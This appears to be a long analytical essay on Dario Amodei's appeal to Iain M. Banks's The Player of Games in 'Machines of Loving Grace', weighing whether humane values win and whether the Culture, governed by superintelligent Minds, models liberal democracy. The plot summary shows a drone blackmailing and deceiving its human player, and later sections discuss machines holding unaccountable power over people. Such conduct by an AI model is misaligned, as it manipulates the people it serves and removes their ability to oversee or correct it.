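# Amodei's appeal to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels in "Machines of Loving Grace"

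## What did Amodei write about the Culture?

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what the world might look like if AI development goes well. Amodei often speaks about the dangers of AI, and he wanted to correct the impression that he expects it to turn out badly. The essay covers biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. In the last few paragraphs, he cites *The Player of Games*, a science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, to support the idea that humane values tend to win in the long run.

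### Banks and the Culture

Banks (1954–2013) published literary novels as Iain Banks and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. Most of his science fiction, nine novels and some shorter pieces, is set in the world of the Culture, a spacefaring society of humanoids and intelligent machines. *The Player of Games* (1988) is the second Culture novel.

The Culture has no money, and nobody in it has to work. Machines produce whatever people want, a condition called post-scarcity. Francis Spufford, in *Iain M Banks' Universe* (2013), an appreciation he wrote when Banks died, described trillions of citizens, human and machine, sharing "a plenty that made money irrelevant". He thought the Culture was a serious attempt to imagine life beyond necessity, where the only sorrows left are those wealth can't remove, and not just a left-wing daydream.

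Minds, AIs vastly more intelligent than any human, run the Culture's ships and the huge artificial habitats where most of its citizens live. Drones are mobile machines, usually about as intelligent as humans, and are citizens like anyone else.

The Culture deals with other civilisations through a branch called Contact, whose secret service, Special Circumstances, manipulates other societies for ends the Culture thinks good. Spufford called Special Circumstances a "far-from-stainless corps of meddlers", and he repeated Banks's joke that the Culture was "hippies with enormous guns". He noted that Banks often had to keep the utopia in the background to tell darker stories, with Special Circumstances standing in for it. *The Player of Games* is one such story, since most of it takes place in a foreign empire.

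### The passage in "Taking stock"

Amodei's essay looks at the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can act on its own. Before the closing section, "Taking stock", he makes large predictions, such as that this AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also hopes, with less confidence, for an end to most poverty and a revival of liberal democracy.

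Amodei then acknowledges that his vision is radical, that many readers will think it an absurd fantasy, and that some may not even want it. Yet it also seems obvious to him, or "overdetermined", as if many different attempts to imagine a good world led to roughly the same place. An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are each enough to bring it about, so he seems to mean that people could start from quite different moral views and still arrive at this vision.

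Amodei describes the Culture as a society based on "principles not unlike those I've laid out here". The novel's hero travels to a repressive, militaristic empire where a complicated battle game decides who leads. The game is complex enough that the way people play it tends to reveal their politics and philosophy. The hero beats the emperor, and Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", even in a game that a ruthlessly competitive society designed. Amodei doesn't name the hero, Jernau Morat Gurgeh, or the empire and its game, which are both called Azad.

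"Not unlike" is a loose comparison, and Amodei doesn't say which principles he has in mind. Candidates include the essay's hopes for an end to disease, much longer lives and wide personal freedom over body and mind, which would be familiar to a reader of Banks. The comparison is less clear for the economy. Amodei thinks that in the long run AI will become so cheap and effective that the present economic system stops making sense, but he doesn't propose to abolish money. He mentions a universal basic income, and also a capitalist economy of AI systems that would hand out resources to humans. He says no one has yet done a good job of imagining what should replace the present system.

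After the novel, Amodei offers his own account of why such values win. They are, he writes, "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". Intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with, and they build on each other in a way that destructive impulses often don't. He works through an example:

- It is easy to agree that children shouldn't die of a disease we can prevent.
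- From there it is easy to agree that everyone's children deserve the same protection.
- It is then not hard to conclude that people should band together and use their intellects to bring this about.

Amodei also argues from common intuitions about punishment. Few people dispute that someone who hurts others unnecessarily should be punished, and it's a short step to the idea that punishments should be consistent from one person to the next. He thinks these ideas, combined with the intuition that people should control their own lives, lead logically to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. He writes that humanity was heading there "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

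This explanation differs from the story about the game, in which Gurgeh defeats an opponent who wants to beat him. In the example about sick children, nobody loses, because each step persuades a few more people until they are all on the same side. A set of values could be very persuasive and still lose to a stronger army, or could win wars without convincing anyone. Amodei moves from one idea to the other without noting the change, so the novel illustrates his conclusion more than it supports it.

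### The role of AI

Amodei gives AI a small part in this account. He writes that it "simply offers an opportunity to get us there more quickly", and that it makes the logic starker and the destination clearer. In his account, humans supply the values and the direction. He never mentions the Minds, the superhuman machines that run the Culture. Someone who knew the Culture only from his paragraph would learn just that it has good values and a talented player.

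The omission is a little surprising given the essay's title, which Amodei took from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967). His first footnote links to the poem. Brautigan pictures people freed from their labours and living among animals in a "cybernetic ecology", with benevolent machines looking after everyone. Readers have long disagreed about whether he meant it sincerely, but either way his machines are guardians, much closer to Banks's Minds than to a technology that speeds up something humanity was already doing.

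Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei gives AI bigger jobs, such as directing scientific research and advising on economic policy. But he doesn't think governments will or should turn economic policy over to an AI, and he says he isn't suggesting that AI systems literally replace judges. His silence about the Minds is at least consistent with these limits.

His views on speed have since become more complicated. In September 2026, the PBS News article *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* quoted him arguing for a slower approach to the most capable models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend). This is consistent with the 2024 essay, where he had already described the risks as the only thing standing between humanity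 and a good future, but "more quickly" is a poor summary of what he now wants from the next few years.

### Footnote 29 and the rule against science fiction

Amodei's footnote to the novel's title begins, "I am breaking my own rule not to make this about science fiction." The rule comes from the essay's introduction, where he gives four reasons why he and Anthropic usually say so little about the benefits of AI. He thinks that talking about risks does more good, because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, and that companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. He also dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage.

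Amodei is objecting to the tone of science fiction, not claiming that its technologies are impossible. He thinks people take claims about the future less seriously when they are presented with uploaded minds, space exploration and a general cyberpunk mood. He also thinks the tone brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and how society's problems will work themselves out, so the result reads like a fantasy for a narrow subculture. He avoids this tone for most of the essay. He prefers "powerful AI" to the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) partly because of that term's associations with science fiction, and he sets mind uploading aside as unlikely within the five to ten years he considers.

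Amodei lapses briefly into science fiction before the footnote, when he suggests in the section on work that perhaps the future economy "runs on Whuffie points". Whuffie is the reputation-based currency in Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), but Amodei names neither the author nor the book. Banks is the only science fiction writer whose novel he names. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024), a commentary from an organisation for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, described him as reluctantly admitting to being a science fiction fan.

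In the footnote, Amodei defends his use of science fiction by saying it is one of the few places where people carry out expansive thought experiments about the future. He thinks it's a bad sign that the genre is so closely tied to one subculture. This is a reasonable excuse for citing a novel, but it doesn't address the worry he raised in the introduction. The Culture books are full of starships, and people in them can store and copy their minds. The books also contain many assumptions about who should hold power and when it is right to interfere with other societies. Amodei takes one result from the novel, the hero's victory, and leaves readers to decide how much of the rest to accept along with it.

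### Scott Alexander and the arc of the moral universe

Amodei adds two brief comparisons. The first is to "a well-known post by Scott Alexander", a psychiatrist and blogger with a large following among people who work on AI. Amodei says the post and the novel share the thesis that competition defeats itself and tends to lead to a society built on compassion and cooperation. He doesn't give the post's title in his text, and a reader who knows Alexander's work might well think of the wrong post.

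The description fits *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), a fable Alexander posted on his blog Slate Star Codex. Two goddesses compete for all living things. The Goddess of Cancer makes life and gives it a single command, to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. The Goddess of Everything Else shows living things something better, and each time they answer that it is lovely but they can't disobey their nature. So she makes cooperation the more successful way to obey the command. Single cells join into bodies, which spread further than the cells that stayed in the swamp. Animals form packs and hives, and warring tribes become civilisations because this makes their chiefs richer.

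The Goddess of Cancer retaliates after every round, first with tumours, then with freeloaders and tribal massacres, and finally with nuclear missiles, but she never permanently undoes the gains. By the end, people have lost all drive to conquer and leave Earth to live among the stars.

Alexander's fable is close to Amodei's thesis, but like Banks's fiction, it is weak evidence because its author decided who would win. The fable also resembles Banks's fiction in having rulers. In the future that the goddess finally shows to humanity, billions of different beings live "ruled over by omnibenevolent angels". Amodei leaves out these rulers, as he does Banks's.

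Alexander's more famous essay on competition, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), argues nearly the opposite. It describes what he calls multipolar traps, in which many parties compete for one thing and whoever sacrifices some other value to get it gains an advantage. The rest must then make the same sacrifice or fall behind, and everyone ends up worse off. Alexander calls this process Moloch, a name taken from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, summarises the traps as game-theoretic races to the bottom. Alexander hopes that humanity can build a "Gardener", a power strong enough to stand above the competition and protect human values from it. Competition doesn't develop into cooperation in this essay, so Amodei's sentence would get it almost backwards. He very probably had *The Goddess of Everything Else* in mind.

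The second comparison is to the "arc of the moral universe". The image comes from Theodore Parker, a Unitarian minister in Massachusetts who campaigned against slavery. In a sermon published in 1853, he admitted he didn't understand the moral universe and could see only a short stretch of its long arc, but was sure from what he saw that it bent towards justice. Martin Luther King Jr. turned this into the sentence most people know, and used it in 1965 at the end of the march from Selma to Montgomery.

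Parker and King both spoke during a struggle they could have lost, and parts of Amodei's essay have the same mood. In the section on governance, he sees no strong reason to believe that AI will inherently favour democracy and peace. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and will take great sacrifice. This fits poorly with his closing claim that humanity was already on its way. He may mean that the tendency holds over centuries, while the outcome of the next decade is uncertain. But then the long-run tendency offers little comfort about the decade in which he expects powerful AI to arrive.

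### Has Amodei mentioned Banks since?

Two of the essays Amodei published in 2026 open with a scene from fiction, though not from Banks's. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published in January, begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilisation one question, it would be how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), called this essay a sequel to the 2024 one. A little further on, Amodei criticises some of those who warn about AI for using language that reminds people of religion or science fiction, so he still objects to such language even though he uses science fiction himself. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), published in June, begins with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature from *The Lord of the Rings*, to illustrate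 how slowly legislatures respond to AI.

Neither opening mentions Banks or the Culture. It's uncertain whether Amodei has returned to the subject in any of his many interviews.

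## Does The Player of Games show that humane values win?

Amodei's summary of *The Player of Games* is accurate about the game itself. Gurgeh plays in a way that expresses the Culture's values, and this puts him ahead of the emperor. But Amodei leaves out how Gurgeh came to be playing and why the empire collapsed afterwards. The Culture is far stronger than the empire, and its secret service deceives nearly everyone involved, including Gurgeh.

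### The plot

Gurgeh is one of the best game players in the Culture, and he is bored. In *Fictional Games and Utopia*, a study of the game of Azad, Gualeni (2021) notes that games give the Culture's citizens some of the discomfort and uncertainty that their society has removed from the rest of life. Gurgeh no longer gets this even from games.

Special Circumstances asks Gurgeh whether he would go on a long journey, but won't tell him more unless he agrees. While he hesitates, a drone named Mawhrin-Skel persuades him to cheat in a match so he can win more perfectly than anyone has before. The drone has apparently lost its place in Special Circumstances because of its unstable personality. Gurgeh cheats, fails to get his perfect win, and learns that the drone has recorded everything. It blackmails him into taking the job on condition that Special Circumstances takes the drone back.

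The job is to play in the tournament of the Empire of Azad. Gurgeh spends the two-year voyage learning the game. About 12,000 players enter the main series, and the winner becomes emperor, though Gurgeh, as a foreign guest, can't win any rank. Players begin with card and dice games to build up their forces, then fight on boards so large that they walk across them to move their pieces.

The empire has three sexes, and one, the apices, dominates the other two. Its elite watch broadcasts of torture, and players can bet their bodies on a match, with castration as the penalty for losing. Flere-Imsaho, a drone that travels with Gurgeh and pretends to be a fussy translator, makes sure he sees the worst of this. Gurgeh goes back to a match he is losing and, without speaking, beats his opponent, a judge, decisively.

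In the final he faces the emperor, Nicosar, in a castle on a planet where a great fire regularly sweeps across the land. Nicosar is winning. Gurgeh has spoken little but the imperial language for a long time, and Flere-Imsaho gets him to spend an evening speaking Marain, the Culture's own language. He then realises that he can play as the Culture, and his game recovers. When Nicosar sees that he will lose, he has his men wreck the castle's fire defences and start a fire closer to it. He tries to kill Gurgeh but dies, along with most of the empire's leadership.

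Flere-Imsaho rescues Gurgeh and tells him that he was a pawn in a plan to overthrow the empire. The empire soon collapses. In the novel's last lines, the narrator turns out to be Flere-Imsaho, which had also been Mawhrin-Skel. The blackmail was therefore also part of the plan, and Gurgeh never finds this out.

### How the match ends

Gurgeh has a winning position in the last match, but Nicosar turns to violence before they finish it. The *Player of Games* page on TV Tropes, a fan-edited wiki, also places his outburst at the point where Gurgeh "is about to beat him". Amodei's statement that Gurgeh defeats the emperor is fair as a description of the board, though under strict rules the game might count as abandoned.

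Nicosar dies when he shoots at Gurgeh and Flere-Imsaho deflects the shot back at him. Banks leaves open whether this was an accident, though TV Tropes treats it as one. Gurgeh later asks the drone whether it was a coincidence, and the drone won't tell him. If it wasn't, a Culture agent assassinated a head of state.

It is harder to tell how far Special Circumstances planned the outcome. It chose Gurgeh, trapped him, and had Flere-Imsaho warn Nicosar that the Culture would invade if Gurgeh won. Nicosar knew how powerful the Culture was, so he could believe the threat. According to TV Tropes, the planners expected Nicosar to panic once defeat looked certain. The page is inconsistent about whether embedded agents then helped bring the empire down or it collapsed on its own. The Culture's ambassador, who was also an agent, helped lead the revolution, so the Culture played at least some part in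 the collapse.

The plan may not have been perfect. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in The New Atlantis, points out that the Minds of Special Circumstances are often surprised. In this novel they seem to know from the start that they haven't worked out Azad's politics. They probably arranged the confrontation expecting it to break the empire, without controlling exactly how.

### How well does the novel fit Amodei's claim?

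The way Gurgeh wins is one part of the plot that supports Amodei. The New Atlantis describes him setting up his side of the board without a hierarchy and with authority widely distributed, as in the Culture. He beats the emperor this way, at a game that the empire designed and uses to justify its rule.

In the match before the final, two of Gurgeh's opponents, who come from rival schools of military thought, lose by destroying each other while he calmly collects points. This is the closest the book comes to the idea that competition is self-defeating.

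But against Nicosar, Gurgeh plays a more aggressive version of his usual style, which TV Tropes calls the "Culture Militant", and sometimes sacrifices his own pieces ruthlessly. If this is a victory for the Culture's values, those values include a good deal of force.

Gurgeh's talent is another problem. The Culture picked one of its best players from trillions of citizens, and an average one would have been eliminated in the first round. Nicosar can't understand how a novice of two years could beat people who have studied Azad all their lives. Part of the explanation is that Gurgeh has spent his own life mastering other games. If so, Azad measures skill at games at least as much as anyone's philosophy. That would discredit the empire, which claims that the best player deserves to rule, but it wouldn't show that the Culture's philosophy is better.

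Nicosar burns down his castle partly because a foreigner has out-thought him, but mainly because he believes that losing means conquest by a civilisation he can't resist. A cruel empire with the Culture's fleet could have made the same threat of invasion and probably caused the same panic. Banks could also have written the novel so that Nicosar won.

Other readers draw different lessons from the book. Gualeni takes the game as a reminder that every political situation, however bad, is uncertain and "retains the possibility of change". This claim is weaker than Amodei's, since a situation that can change can also get worse. *A Political History of the Future* (2018), a column on Banks's science fiction, calls it an "ever-baffling question" whether readers should side with the Culture at all.

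### Amodei's argument without the novel

Amodei's explanation of why humane values win doesn't depend on Gurgeh, so it could be right even if the novel is poor evidence for it. He argues that people share certain intuitions, and that as these gradually accumulate and are extended to everyone, they tend to lead towards the rule of law and democracy.

Amodei doesn't use AI as a premise in this argument. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, say that he credits the Culture's success to its use of AI to cut competition short, but he doesn't write this.

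Amodei's example of sick children is a good test because few people would dispute its starting point, that a child's death is bad. But agreeing on that doesn't settle who must pay to prevent such deaths.

The next step in the argument is that everyone's children deserve the same protection. This is much easier to say than to act on, and people haven't fully acted on it despite knowing the argument for a long time. Most parents would spend far more on their own child than on a stranger's, and many wouldn't think this wrong. Amodei reports that income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and that many existing health measures still haven't reached everyone who needs them.

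The last step is to band together and solve the problem. Each country may prefer to let the others pay, and corruption can waste what they contribute. Some joint efforts do succeed, and Amodei cites the elimination of smallpox in the 1970s. But the Soviet Union proposed that campaign and donated large amounts of vaccine, so governments can agree about children's health and work together on it while disagreeing completely about democracy. The example is therefore better evidence for cooperation than for the democracy at the end of his argument.

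The intuitions can also conflict. Amodei worries that some people will refuse the benefits of AI, as some now refuse vaccines, and that the gap between them and everyone else will grow. He doesn't think it is ethical to coerce them. Overriding their refusal might be fairer to their children, but it would violate their autonomy. If people settle conflicts like this differently, a million small decisions won't lead to a single outcome.

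Even a sound intuition can gradually lead to something terrible. According to TV Tropes, the novel's custom of betting one's own body began as an attempt to make Azad fairer to the poor, by letting people without money stake a part of their body instead. The custom is fictional but not absurd, and each step towards it could have seemed reasonable at the time.

Amodei's most interesting claim is that humane intuitions accumulate better than destructive impulses, but he gives little evidence for it. Some moral changes do seem to last, which supports the claim. Slavery was once legal across much of the world, and no government now defends it openly. But group loyalty, obedience and the desire for revenge can accumulate too. They also unite people, usually against somebody else. Large armies and long-lived empires depend on extensive cooperation, so cooperation in itself doesn't favour humane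 ends.

### Two other explanations of why cooperation or the Culture wins

Alexander's fable on Slate Star Codex has a clearer mechanism than Amodei's argument. At each stage, cooperation succeeds because it helps a group outcompete its rivals. Everyone in the fable also finds cooperation morally attractive, but its success doesn't depend on that.

This means competition never defeats itself. It moves up a level, from cells to animals and then to tribes and nations, and the weapons get worse. The mechanism also stops working once all of humanity has joined together, because there is no outside rival left to make cooperation advantageous. Alexander gets past this point by having the goddess announce that people's old nature has worn away. It's a lovely ending, but it is the step that most needs an explanation, and Amodei needs the same step if he expects a compassionate society to last.

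In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considered a related question, how human values might survive in a world where many AIs compete. One commenter in the online discussion *When does competition lead to recognisable values* accepts that evolution and game theory can explain many human drives and social norms, but worries that it is "a sleight of hand" to call whatever emerges from such a process human values in the sense people care about. For example, traders can cooperate without compassion if they keep their promises because cheating would lose them business.

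The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), explains the Culture's success without giving its values any moral credit. In the past, he argues, cultures spread mainly because they supported effective institutions. People imitated Rome because Rome was powerful. Today nearly every country accepts the need for a market economy and a bureaucratic state, so the major cultures are left to compete on how well they spread. Heath borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a piece of culture that gets copied as genes do. A meme can spread without benefiting the people who pass it on, as a chain letter does.

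Heath thinks Banks imagined this process several centuries further on, when machines have solved the practical problems, so the most contagious culture wins. The Culture reproduces through Contact. Its citizens have everything except a sense of being useful, and they get this by remaking other societies in the Culture's image. They see this as helping the good side win, but Heath writes that from the outside the Culture isn't so different from the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every species it meets. He thinks *The Player of Games* is where Banks most obviously gets readers to sympathise with the Culture.

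Heath also explains why a board game can destroy an empire. He describes Azad as an extreme case of a society whose culture and institutions depend on each other. The game holds the empire together, so the empire collapses when the emperor loses. On this reading, the collapse is stronger evidence that Azad was brittle than that the Culture is good. A society that chose its leaders in some other way could have survived losing the match.

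Amodei and Heath are closer than they first appear. Amodei writes that certain intuitions are hard to argue with, which would help them spread. Heath would agree that they spread, but he would deny that this proves them right, since a harmful idea could spread just as easily. Amodei's phrase "clear moral force" suggests that he thinks these ideas persuade people because they are true. They may well be true, but he would need an argument for that beyond the fact that they win. Heath, however, offers only an interpretation of some novels and a theory of history, which don't show that people adopt liberal values merely because those values are good at spreading.

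### Is the ending consistent with the section on peace and governance?

Amodei's doubts about democracy in the fourth section of his essay, on peace and governance, rest partly on history. He thinks economic and technological development tends to lead to democracy and peace, but he calls this "a very loose trend" and lists its failures. At the start of the 20th century, people thought they had put war behind them. About thirty years ago, Francis Fukuyama wrote of a final triumph of liberal democracy, which hasn't happened. American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China, but it didn't.

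Amodei adds that AI can help both sides in a conflict and seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. This makes his closing remark about speed puzzling, because a technology that helps both sides could get us to democracy more quickly, or to something much worse.

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' advantage at the end of the Cold War.

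A reader can reconcile the two sections by supposing that humane values tend to win when people are free to hear the arguments and act on them, and that somebody has to protect that freedom. Amodei comes close to saying this in the fourth section, where he expects that if democracies control the most powerful AI, better health and education will increase support for democracy and uncensored information will weaken dictators. He calls the result a level playing field, but it would be level only for ideas, because one side would hold overwhelming military power.

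The essay's closing omits this condition, which changes the claim a good deal. If humane values prevail only after a coalition has outbuilt its rivals, then their success depends largely on the coalition's strength. The strategy also requires democracies to compete very hard, yet only a few pages later Amodei endorses the idea that competition is self-defeating. He could reply that the aim is to win this competition in order to end it. That position is coherent, but it is very different from the closing's account of a million small decisions that bring everyone onto the same side.

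Amodei's entente strategy is quite close to what happens in *The Player of Games*, where a much stronger power makes resistance look hopeless and the other side gives way. The novel fits that strategy better than the paragraph in which Amodei cites it. The biggest difference is that his coalition would make its offer openly and hope that its rivals accepted, whereas the emperor in the novel sets fire to the castle.

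Amodei has since attached conditions to his optimism. In January 2026, Axios reported that he still expected humanity to come through the arrival of powerful AI, but only if governments and the leaders of AI companies were candid with people and took the threats more seriously. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to his essay of that month, still describes his strategy as relying on humanity's history of pulling through, seemingly at the last minute.

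## Is a society run by machines a fair model for liberal democracy?

Amodei expects humane intuitions to lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, but the Culture has only some of these. Banks (1994) described its customs, politics and daily life directly in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to Usenet for him.

### A society without laws

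The Culture has manners instead of laws. Banks writes that people stop talking to someone who behaves badly, don't invite them to parties, and publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them. Property crime hardly exists, because anyone can have almost anything. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. An AI with a personality problem can choose redesign, a smaller role or supervised exile.

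The Culture assigns a murderer a slap-drone, a machine that follows them and does nothing except prevent another murder. This system is humane by most standards. Heath counts criminal justice among the institutions that technology has made unnecessary in the Culture.

The Culture's way of dealing with murderers isn't the rule of law, though, which usually means that a society publishes its rules in advance, applies them equally, and holds its rulers to them, with independent courts to settle disputes. Banks doesn't explain who decides that someone is a murderer, or how an innocent person would get rid of a slap-drone. Amodei reaches the rule of law by starting from the idea that punishments should be consistent from one person to the next. Withholding party invitations is a very inconsistent punishment, since a charming offender will still get invited and an awkward one may have had no invitations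 to lose.

The closest thing to a legal procedure in Banks's notes deals with parents who mistreat a child, including by denying the child an education. People close to the family can supervise the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small-scale vote. A liberal democracy would want a court involved, because neighbours can be wrong about an unpopular family.

### How the Culture votes

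The Culture looks much better as a democracy. Anyone may propose a referendum on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If the issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. On paper, the Culture is more democratic than any existing country, where voters mostly choose representatives every few years.

These votes included one on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a fanatically religious civilisation. The Culture's ships and habitats voted separately, and the minority declared itself neutral. Many of its members never rejoined. Few states would let a dissenting province sit out a war. Banks thought living in space made opting out possible, because a government can't easily hold on to self-sufficient ships and habitats.

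The Culture also has checks that don't involve voting. Citizens can change sex over about a year, so if society treated one sex better, more people would switch to it, and the pressure for equality would grow. If most people chose to spend their lives drugged, everyone would know something was badly wrong with ordinary life. These checks work because people can leave an arrangement they dislike.

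The problem is how the Culture carries out votes. Most citizens live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats that each have a controlling AI called a Hub. A Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out what the voters decide, while humans take turns as liaison officers and have little executive power. Real democracies also leave most of this work to unelected officials, but voters can remove the ministers, and ministers can discipline the officials. Banks's notes contain no procedure for dealing with a Hub that ignores a referendum. They do include a rule that people's access to power should be in inverse proportion to their desire for it, but this would only keep ambitious humans away from power and would not restrain the machines that already have it.

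Votes count for less on starships, where Banks says even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen when its guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. His often-quoted remark that humans have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites" describes life on these ships, not every citizen's political status. It covers drones as well as humans, because the ships can run without either. Still, a Hub runs or helps to run an Orbital's transport, manufacturing, maintenance and communications, so the people who live there depend on a machine nearly as much as a ship's passengers do.

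### The case that the Culture is liberal

In his New Atlantis essay on Banks, the literary critic Alan Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy "Liberalism writ not just large but as large as possible". Its citizens decide where to live, what to own and what mood to be in. They can tell the Minds to stop monitoring their conversations, and the Minds seem to comply, at least for a while. Banks's notes support this reading, describing a self-consciously rational and sceptical society where education lasts a lifetime and nothing is compulsory. Of the three things Amodei names, Enlightenment values are the easiest to find in the Culture.

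Jacobs also writes that the Culture has nothing we would call a government, and that the Minds hold all the power. This doesn't contradict his main claim, because liberalism is about how much power anyone should have over another person's life, while democracy is about who should hold whatever power remains. For example, a tolerant king could leave his subjects free, and an elected majority could persecute a minority. Liberal democracy needs both personal freedom and popular control of rulers, and the Culture is much stronger on personal freedom.

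Other readers have read the Culture as anarchist. Gillis (2008) described it as an anarchist society in *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism* and complained that the anarchist movement had virtually ignored the novels. In November 2026, the critic Paul Graham Raven said in *cultural critique commencing* that he would reread all of Banks's science fiction with Jacobs's essay as his guide. He wanted to know how both left-wing fans and "market-fundamentalist titans of the tech world" could hold up the Culture as an example. He answers that the Culture is liberal, and that both groups are closer to the liberal centre, and to each other, than they like to believe. He credits Jacobs with arguing against the anarchist reading, but Jacobs argues only for the liberal one.

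A simpler explanation than Raven's is that the two groups may like different things about the Culture. One could admire a world without bosses and the other a world without regulators, even if they share no politics. If Raven is right, his explanation gives some support to Amodei's claim that his vision is "overdetermined", since two hostile groups admire the same imaginary society. But Raven also thinks readers have to ignore a lot in the novels to see the Culture as something to aspire to.

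### The case against: freedom by permission

The Culture's citizens are free because the Minds let them be. Political philosophers in the republican tradition have long illustrated this problem with the example of a slave whose master happens to be kind. The slave may do as he likes all day, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him.

Jacobs writes that the Minds invented the Marain language to shape how its speakers think, and that they oversee entertainment and the drugs citizens' glands produce on demand. According to Banks, political debate takes place mostly over the information network, and on an Orbital the Hub routes that network's communications. A referendum is a weak check on a machine that also handles the debate and will carry out the result, especially if other Minds designed the language of the debate.

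The notes also don't explain what keeps the Minds benevolent. AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for almost all of its history. Banks writes that they are built to want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts. He doesn't mention any requirement to obey humans or respect a vote.

The Minds make terrible mistakes as well. In the background to *Look to Windward* (2000), Contact secretly encouraged a reform movement among the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system, and set off a civil war that killed billions. Jacobs suspects that the Minds are good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs, and much worse at predicting anyone else. At the end of the same novel, a Culture assassin kills its target with great cruelty, although nobody is there to be deterred. An elected government responsible for a disaster like the Chelgrian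 war could expect to lose office, but Banks's notes describe no way for the Culture's citizens to vote out their Minds.

An online essay, *the culture novels as a dystopia*, argues that the Minds' control is absolute and that citizens are trapped without realising it. On this view, even Special Circumstances is a sham, because the Minds could build avatars that would do the work better than its human agents. Banks almost concedes this when he writes that Contact's good works let humans feel "vicariously useful". That could be kindness or a way of keeping people quiet. But absolute control is hard to reconcile with the fact that some habitats refused to join the Idiran War. Individuals can also leave the Culture, though they lose its technology and Contact monitors them.

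In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) raises the same worry about Amodei's essay, which he reads as describing a future where "loving, paternalistic intelligences" do everything essential and humans enjoy the results. Zhou rejects any single authority over humanity, however benevolent. He argues that because people's aims conflict, even within one person, a permanent peace creates permanent losers who are right to resist it. The Culture partly escapes this objection because it has many Minds and lets dissenters leave.

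The essay's religious language is only weak evidence that Amodei longs to submit to gods, though its ending can be read that way. "Loving grace" sounds religious, the last lines include the phrase "transcendent beauty", and the novel he chose comes from a series in which godlike machines look after everyone. On this reading, humanity's small role is to create its new gods, and it may never be able to get rid of them. But Amodei borrowed the title from a poem, and people call plenty of things transcendent without wanting to worship them. His comments on courts and the economy are better evidence of what he wants.

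### Who would rule in Amodei's future?

Amodei argues that the law tries to be impartial but relies on vague standards, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which biased humans must interpret. He thinks AI is the first technology that can make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. AI systems could at least work alongside judges, he says, though he doesn't suggest replacing them. Researchers could study how such a system was trained and look inside it for hidden biases, which they can't do with a judge. He also suggests using AI to monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights.

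This is nearly the opposite of the Culture's arrangement, since the laws and the judges both stay. But the machine's advice could still end up deciding cases. If judges had to explain themselves only when they departed from that advice, most would probably follow it. Openness about how the system works would reduce this problem but not remove it.

His remarks on the economy come closer to machine rule. One possibility he raises is a capitalist economy of AI systems, in which the AIs would decide what it makes sense to reward in people, using a judgement "ultimately derived from human values". He also lists a universal basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of the answer, and the possibility that human work stays valuable in some unexpected way. He says that all these ideas have many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation, and that people may have to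 fight to prevent exploitative or dystopian results.

In one respect, that economy would give machines more say over individuals than the Minds have. The Culture doesn't make people earn ordinary goods. When something is scarce, such as seats for a concert in *Look to Windward*, citizens bargain for it among themselves, trading dinner invitations and even agreeing to go camping with people they can't stand. Amodei's AI systems would have to judge what each person's conduct was worth. He doesn't say whether humans could vote to change the standard. If they could, the economy would resemble a welfare system run by software. If they couldn't, machines would control most people's incomes, and elections would decide much less than they do now.

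Amodei offers this only as a possibility, and his later writing points towards democracy. Brock (2026), in *The Post-Ideological Pose*, quotes Amodei's suggestion in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the AI age could show democracy to be "the only viable form of government". Brock objects that technology can't settle how people ought to live together. The objection is fair, but someone who wanted government by Minds would be unlikely to suggest that AI could vindicate democracy.

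### Can the values be separated from the rulers?

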